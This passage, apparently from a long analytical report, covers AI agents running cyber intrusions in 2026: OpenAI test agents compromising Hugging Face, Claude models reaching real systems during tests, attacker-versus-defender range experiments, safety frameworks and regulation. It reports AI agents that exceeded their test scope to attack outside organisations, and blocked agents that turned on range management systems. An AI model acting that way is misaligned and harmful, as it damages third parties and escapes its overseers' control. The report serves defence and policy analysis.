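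Horatau also argues that much of what OpenAI reports as the model's ability depended on the environment it ran in. OpenAI's own findings partly support him. The research model had trained during a period when agents could already leave each other messages and reach the internet, and training had rewarded it for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI did not intend. The model may therefore have learned in training some of what it appeared to invent in July.

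But poor isolation at OpenAI explains only why the agents were free to attack another company, not how they got from a leaked credential to administrator rights in a network they had never seen. Hugging Face's mistakes partly explain that, including the account with excessive rights and keys stored where a compromised machine could read them. noze considers these mistakes more important than the unknown vulnerabilities. However, many companies make similar mistakes, and an agent that can find and combine them is dangerous to all those companies.

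The two views are therefore compatible. The evidence for a failure of isolation is stronger, because OpenAI documents each missed warning. The evidence for a leap in ability is harder to judge, because nobody has had a skilled human team attack the same network for comparison. Still, the agents completed a whole intrusion against a real company, while AISI's best results at the time only suggested that this was possible.

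### Other tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own cyber test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that they gained access during capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular. The search missed some runs, and Anthropic later found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also got into a real system in January 2026.

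Those intrusions needed much less skill. According to ThreatCluster's *Claude Models Breach Security During Cyber Evaluations*, the test environments had internet access by mistake, and the models got into real systems through weak passwords and services that required no sign-in. The models treated those systems as part of the exercise. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests in 2026, again mostly by basic methods.

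## Where can defenders stop an intrusion run by AI?

Blocking an entire phase of the kill chain should stop an attack, but companies usually protect particular machines and accounts. An attacker who fails at one machine can try another, and an AI agent can keep doing so with little effort.

### Breaking one link

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests this idea on a simulated network of six machines, where an attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to capture flags. When nobody defended the network, the attacker captured all six flags. The researchers then put a defending agent on one of the two web servers. The defender secured that server within five minutes, but the attacker broke in through the other one, which had the same vulnerability, and still captured four flags.

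Another network had 30 machines, including ten web servers with the same vulnerability. The attacker captured 20 flags without a defender and between 18 and 21 when a defender protected a single machine. It captured none in either network when the defence covered every machine, whether with a separate agent on each machine or one agent that had administrator rights over all of them. In the larger network, the single agent cost as little as $1.31 to run.

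Agents blocked by one barrier may also look for unexpected routes. In other tests in the same paper, blocked attackers targeted the range's own management systems and the defender's machine until the researchers told them not to.

Small gaps are also more dangerous when an attacker checks every system. Suppose a company has 100 systems that could let an intruder in, and has secured 95 of them. An attacker with time to check only five at random would find an unsecured one about 23% of the time, while an agent that checks all 100 would always find one. To lower the agent's chance to 23%, the company would have to cut the chance of a gap in each system from 5% to about 0.3%.

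A single barrier can still be enough if every route to the attacker's goal crosses it. A company that can restore its systems from backups the attacker can't reach has less need to pay a ransom, however the attacker got in. But backups don't help if the attacker threatens to publish stolen data. Many routes also depend on command and control, which is hard to block completely. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their instructions through well-known public websites.

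### Closing routes

Installing security updates removes attack routes that depend on known vulnerabilities, but it can't help with products that no longer receive updates. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC tells organisations to replace such products or bring them back into support, especially if outsiders can reach them.

Patching also does not fix weak passwords. In a simulated company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent used default passwords, reused passwords, and the company's own administrative tools to take over 11 machines without exploiting any software vulnerabilities.

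Defenders can reduce internet exposure by removing systems from the public internet or putting them behind a secure sign-in. An attacker then needs a valid account or a foothold elsewhere before attacking those systems. This would have helped against the intruder who entered a South Korean bank through a little-noticed service for loan brokers, if the brokers could have managed without open access.

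Separating networks and limiting privileges both reduce what an intruder can do after getting in. The intruder has to find a way across each network boundary, and a stolen password opens fewer systems. Both measures matter particularly against Artex because, as Todd reports in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, its users often get in through access that organisations have already granted to someone. At Hugging Face, one account with far more rights than it needed gave the agents control of several clusters.

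Even with these measures, a route may remain. The two Astra models took over Zero Energy despite its separate domains and dedicated administrator machine. But a well-designed network should make an intrusion take longer and require more attempts, which gives defenders more chances to notice it.

### Noticing the intruder

Logs record events such as sign-ins and account changes, and endpoint monitoring tracks what programs do on each machine. Decoys are fake accounts, files or servers that no employee has a reason to use, so any activity involving them is suspicious. Decoys should work well against an agent that tries every password it finds, unless the agent learns to recognise them.

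How much of an intrusion defenders detect depends heavily on the quality of their monitoring. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI ran AI agents against a test copy of its own cloud platform that had the same defences as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic.

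Monitoring systems also need protection. In the simulated company network, a defending agent changed the administrators' passwords but left default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker signed in there, found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands, and used it to take over the domain.

The NCSC finds current attack frameworks noisy, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives think attackers can already move quickly and blend in, even when their tools leave recognisable traces. Both views can be right, because a trace helps only if the victim records it and knows what it means. Hugging Face's tools raised several alerts before anyone acted on them.

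### One hour or twelve

Suppose an intruder sets off an alert at the start of an attack and would need three hours to gain privileged access, roughly the pace of the fastest Artex cases. A team that cuts the intruder off within an hour does so at least two hours before that point, and may only need to isolate one machine and reset one password.

A team that takes twelve hours gives the intruder nine hours with privileged access. In Anthropic's example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude took two to six hours to explore a database and collect its contents, so nine hours could be enough to steal the data. The intruder may also have created new accounts by then, so the team would have to search much more of the network before it could be sure the intruder was gone.

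Alerts often come later than this. The one-hour team will stop the three-hour intruder only if it notices the intrusion within the first two hours. The twelve-hour team will be too late to prevent privileged access even if it notices the intrusion immediately. The table shows the chance that each team acts in time, assuming an intruder not yet noticed has the same chance of being noticed each hour. It also shows the chances if better defences slow the intruder to nine hours.

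| Time to notice half of intruders | One-hour team, three-hour intruder | One-hour team, nine-hour intruder | Twelve-hour team, either intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 29% | 75% | 0% |
| 1 day | 6% | 21% | 0% |

If a team takes one hour to respond and notices half of intruders within four hours, slowing the attack from three hours to nine helps as much as noticing intruders four times as fast. Closing routes and improving detection therefore support each other. Neither helps the team that takes twelve hours to respond, because even the slower attack finishes in nine.

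A slow response may still prevent theft or damage. The agents at Hugging Face copied the large test file about 25 hours after they ran their first command on a live machine. If the company had noticed that command at once and taken twelve hours to remove the agents, it would have stopped them before they copied the file, but not before they gained administrator-level access, which took them about eight hours.

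### AI attackers against AI defenders

Few published experiments have put an AI attacker against an active defender in a whole network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes some of the most detailed. The experiments used the small networks and two larger ones, built by a company that supplies exercises to armed forces and governments. One of the larger networks was the simulated company network, with about 20 machines. The other had about 15, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency.

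Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. The defender had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for the company that supplied the two networks.

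| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | 16 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

When defending the company network, Opus 4.6 made the attacker take almost three times as long but did not stop it. The smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The faster detection achieved almost nothing because alias2-mini didn't respond effectively. It never changed the domain's passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine.

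In the network with two organisations, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker within 32 minutes and contained it within 48. The smaller model put many of its defences in the wrong places, but the attacker failed. The researchers attribute this mainly to precautions already in the network, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-in attempts.

The two zeros probably make the defenders look better than they were. Both runs ended in under seven hours, whereas the attacker needed about 48 hours to take over the undefended network. The attacker took over three machines in an undefended session of just over four hours, so the defences may well have helped. But each defender was tested only once on each network, so chance could have strongly affected the results.

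In the experiment, Opus 4.6 contained the attacker mainly by blocking its network address, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get around the block. Blocking an address would have done little against ARTEX-Harvester, whose operator kept changing addresses. But the attacker in the experiment started with far less information than the defender, as many real intruders do.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026) also uses an AI defender. In its experiment, Opus 4.6 imitates five hacking groups in two range scenarios, and the defender again gets a 30-minute head start. The experiment measures stealth by recording how long each attacker operates before the defender first detects it, and what led to the detection. An earlier study by Balassone and colleagues, cited in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, found no statistically significant difference between attacking and defending agents in contests where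 they did both. None of these experiments measures how a human security team would perform against an AI attacker.

### What the NCSC advises

The NCSC's experience of real attacks supports taking basic precautions. Martin reports that in November 2026 the agency said good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen from AI-assisted attackers. This covers only the attacks the agency knows about, and many organisations may still be vulnerable because they don't follow good practice.

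On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), organisations should remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and move many of the remaining systems behind identity checks or a company's private connection. They should patch what is still exposed within hours instead of days and monitor it continuously for signs of compromise.

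The NCSC also tells organisations to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. Until then, organisations should assume intruders may already have compromised those systems. Across the rest of the network, it recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, or a second proof of identity where passkeys aren't possible. It also recommends keeping tested backups and practising incident response.

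The agency thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It also thinks defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. It says the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It expects openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027. AISI estimates that these models are four to six months behind the best ones, which would mean they reach that level in the spring, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November.

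Little of this advice is new, but the deadline for patching is much tighter. Patching within hours leaves attackers less time to turn a published fix into an exploit, as an open model did in Lee's Firefox experiments. It also leaves defenders less time to check whether the update will break something.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacking agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because an exploit works or malware contacts its operator, and automated systems are good at tasks with such clear results. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

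Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker may lose very little when an attack fails, but a defender acts on systems that people are using. A faulty update can cut off employees' remote access, and a badly chosen firewall rule can stop a business from working. Chismon therefore thinks that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. This slows defenders down while attackers are getting faster.

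The experiments with AI defenders give him some support. In the 30-machine network, the defenders that kept the attacker from capturing any flags did so by making every server unreachable. A real company that did this would also have halted much of its own business. The researchers scored the defenders by how few flags the attacker captured, so this counted as complete success. A better test would also measure whether employees and customers could still use the network.

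His argument is weaker for some parts of an attack. An intruder trying to stay hidden can't easily tell whether it has been detected, because defenders may be watching without reacting. Claude's false reports in the GTG-1002 campaign caused a similar problem. Neither problem matters much in mass crime.

Some defensive actions are also safe enough to automate now. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. For riskier work, the NCSC asks organisations to consider how many systems an action could affect, how important those systems are, how predictable the result is and whether they can undo it. By these criteria, disconnecting one employee's laptop for an hour is a much better candidate for automation than shutting down a company's sign-in system.

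The agency is also working on more autonomous defences. According to Computer Weekly, it plans to develop agents that look for weaknesses and others that defend against them, without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon says that organisations can't wait for such systems and should keep improving their security by conventional means.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

Defenders can avoid much of the risk by using AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI tried this for two weeks on a test copy of its research platform, which contained no real data. The AI agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to gain more rights, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

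AISI's staff used three methods: they asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code, let an agent probe the running system by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The code review produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. It was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports.

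Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found a serious weakness that AISI had not known about. It allowed an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data through a five-step chain, without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in model time. AISI then fixed the weakness.

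This kind of work largely avoids Chismon's two objections. The agent gets a clear signal when it reaches data it shouldn't be able to read, and a mistake in a test copy doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The defender also has the source code and can start from inside, while an outside attacker first has to find a way in. So AI may already help defenders find weaknesses almost as much as it helps attackers, even if it isn't ready to respond to live intrusions.

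The advantage depends on having people who can act on the results. AISI had engineers who knew the platform well, and the £1,000 did not include their time. A small company without such staff could probably afford the model but might not be able to tell a serious finding from a false alarm or make the repair safely.

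## How do company policies and laws treat this ability?

AI companies and governments can restrict a capable model before an attacker uses it. Most of their rules don't treat end-to-end intrusion as a separate category. A model can reach each of OpenAI's cyber thresholds through either end-to-end intrusion or skill at exploits. European law includes both in the broader category of cyber offence.

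### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three areas, including cybersecurity, and each has a High and a Critical level.

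OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI lists two ways a model could do this but introduces them with "including", so others might also count. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. One concerns zero-day exploits, which use vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

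| Level | Exploits | Whole operations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" |
| Critical | Builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention | Can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only a general goal |

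A model needs to meet only one of the conditions in a row to get that row's rating, so an outsider can't tell from the rating alone whether the model can run an intrusion or only write very good exploits.

Another OpenAI category, "long-range autonomy", comes closer to end-to-end intrusion. OpenAI defines it as carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including deceiving people where the attack requires it. But this is a research category with no threshold of its own. Its main effect is that a model already rated High or Critical in a tracked area needs a report on safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that its developers and users did not intend).

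### How other companies word it

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a separate level for whole attacks, which a model reached if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. A second level covered helping an amateur carry out severe attacks. By the September 2025 version, a single cyber level had replaced both. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

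The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, which it described as greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples included finding chains of zero-day exploits and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Both companies revise these documents regularly, so the comparison below applies only to the versions named.

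| Rule | Target | Human involvement | Novelty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | Little, since the model automates the work | Not required | Central to the definition |
| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | Hardened critical systems | None | Unknown vulnerabilities | Many systems |
| OpenAI, Critical (operations) | Hardened | A person sets the goal | New strategies | Not mentioned |
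| Google DeepMind, 2024 (autonomy) | Weakly defended organisations | None | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not specified | Any, if the model adds enough harm | Not required | Severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not specified | Any | Given as an example | Given as an example |

The choice of target matters most for small organisations. Claude Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones would have been good evidence that it had reached Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level. It would be weak evidence for either of OpenAI's whole-operation conditions, because that network was not well defended. Yet Murphy and Stone expect the many badly defended organisations to suffer most if attacks become cheap. OpenAI could still rate such a model High for removing a bottleneck, but that would be a judgement call.

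Recent attacks also lack the novelty that the thresholds describe. The NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers in late 2026 were using familiar weaknesses. A model that only exploited such weaknesses, however quickly and cheaply, would not be Critical by OpenAI's definition. This is reasonable for a level meant to identify a new kind of threat, but a model can do a great deal of damage by ordinary means without reaching it.

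### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol at that level that summer. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI explained that Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

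Most of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns exploits. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, Astra got the maximum score even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that some of these vulnerabilities were in Astra's training data. In one case, the model failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and used a different one it had memorized.

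OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In another test, based on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

Company experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. It took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some standard protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary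 user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can develop serious exploits without expert help. They less clearly support the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems", since OpenAI's experts describe only two such targets. Irregular's tests also found vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating depends partly on how much protection a system needs to count as hardened, and the framework doesn't define this in measurable terms.

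The system card has less about whole operations. The closest test is Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra's success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection.

### GPT-6.2 and AISI's results

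OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with the same rating, Critical for cybersecurity. The new system card, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also gives this rating to the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its main model for everyday work. About eleven weeks earlier, only one exceptional model had this rating, which is OpenAI's highest for cybersecurity.

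Two weeks later, AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models, as Constantin reports. This was useful outside evidence on the second condition, about which OpenAI had published less. But no one was defending the network, and it's unclear from OpenAI's wording whether a target without defenders counts as hardened.

### What the rating triggered

Under the 2025 framework, a model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before release and strong security against theft. Cybersecurity is the only tracked area in which a High rating also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why internal use needs these safeguards.

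The rule for Critical is stricter and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a partial halt. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued with smaller runs under tighter controls. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

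Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when OpenAI specified the new standard and whether the halt should have begun when it first suspected a Critical rating or only when it confirmed one. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, says the framework does not state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

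According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating led to encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, and monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning. Staff had to test the model's alignment before anyone could use it internally.

OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to refuse harmful requests. On prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems check conversations and block prohibited answers, which for users without special access include help with large-scale vulnerability research and chained exploits. OpenAI can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep trying to get prohibited answers.

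Even at 91.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts of that kind would have about a 59% chance of getting the model to answer at least one. The other layers exist partly for this reason, since repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice the account. Four outside companies tried to defeat the full set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own searches found new methods of getting help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

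These protections must cover whole campaigns as well as single answers. The GTG-1002 operators divided their attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and OpenAI assumes in its planning for Astra that attackers will spread steps across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios include a self-spreading exploit, disruption of industrial systems, and an intrusion into international finance that causes billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI is planning for whole intrusions, although most of its published evidence is about exploits.

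Another monitor checks whether the model is acting outside its user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the model instead of approving each action beforehand.

The safeguards also need regular fixes. OpenAI changed what both new models would refuse after finding that the models had become easier to trick, according to Mowshowitz's excerpts from the GPT-6.2 system card.

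### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. It names four risks that developers must always assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and the code's examples include automated vulnerability discovery, writing exploits, use in operations and scaling up attacks. End-to-end intrusion falls within this description. The code sets no test score or success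 rate at which a model becomes too risky, and leaves developers to define their own levels.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four headings. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. European rules therefore require a company to follow a process and justify its decisions to a regulator, but the company still supplies much of the substance.

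Another law that OpenAI's document addresses, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, comes closer to treating autonomous attacks as a separate category. The dangers it names include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm but far above the cost of a typical intrusion. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents.

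### The Commission's powers and the reported investigations

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

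The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed intrusions by agents that were being tested.

The cases could be difficult because the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption protects the companies. The model that did most of the work at Hugging Face never went on sale, which helps OpenAI's argument. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached live systems. This exclusion seems to be written for planned trials, so it isn't clear that it applies to an accidental escape.

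If the lawyers are right, the Act would do little about the best-documented intrusion by autonomous agents so far, even though it regulates what the same companies sell. The Commission could still examine whether the companies' released models have adequate safeguards.

### Thresholds and tests that models outgrow

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag test between August and November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and another test it had used to assess the High level, because its models scored too well for either to be informative. ExploitBench may soon be retired too, since Astra got a perfect score on it.

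OpenAI can reply that its thresholds are written in words and don't depend on any one test. It can replace an easy test with a harder one and keep the same threshold, as it did with the vulnerabilities from summer 2026. Tests on real, up-to-date products should also stay useful for longer, because the makers keep improving the products. AISI's harder ranges serve the same purpose for whole intrusions.

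This only partly solves the problem, because vaguer wording gives a company more freedom to decide whether a result meets it. Models can also reach the top level. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so the rating can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a later model that is much better at intrusions. A company could add a level, or require specific safeguards when a model achieves a specific result, such as finishing a range while defenders respond.

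### Restrictions that also affect defenders

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers because they have to find vulnerabilities, check whether someone could exploit them, and test their own networks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models. Hugging Face's investigators also ran into refusals from Claude.

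OpenAI's Daybreak programme places fewer restrictions on approved users. Its Blue tier gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber safeguards, and its Red tier gave access to a specialised security model. For Astra, a small group of testers got advanced access first, and Blue users were to get it later.

In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a vulnerability was real, and the Blue version completed 92%. For authorised attack exercises, the standard version scored 7.4% and Blue scored 76.9%. Blue still has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

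These figures suggest that OpenAI can give defenders most of what they need without giving everyone the same access. Defenders outside the programme miss out. A hospital with one IT technician is less likely to apply than a bank with a security team, and probably needs the help more. Such organisations may have to rely on security companies that have access and on software makers that fix vulnerabilities sooner.

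Approved accounts also become worth stealing. Individual users must turn on extra account security to use Blue, and OpenAI continues to monitor them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the security model of that name as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should help prevent accidents, but someone using a stolen account could set a false scope.

### Open-weight models

None of these access limits apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can run them on private hardware, where no company can see their requests or close their accounts, and can retrain them to refuse less. Most Artex users already rely on cheap open-weight models from DeepSeek.

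The AI Act covers open-weight models. It exempts some of them from certain paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The Commission could require a developer to assess cyber risks before release, or keep a model off the European market. But it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Artex, for example, spread after its developer withdrew it. A criminal outside Europe would also have little reason to care whether a model was lawfully on sale there.

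Supporters of company safeguards can answer that even a temporary delay is valuable. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind, which would put them at GPT-6 Astra's level between January and March 2027. Approved defenders can use the restricted models to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have equivalent tools. The benefit depends on organisations installing the fixes, and the delay helps less with reused passwords and excessive permissions, which intruders can exploit without any new vulnerability.

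A capable open-weight model could also lead to weaker restrictions on closed ones. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must decide that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The last condition would be easy to meet if the other model had almost no protections.
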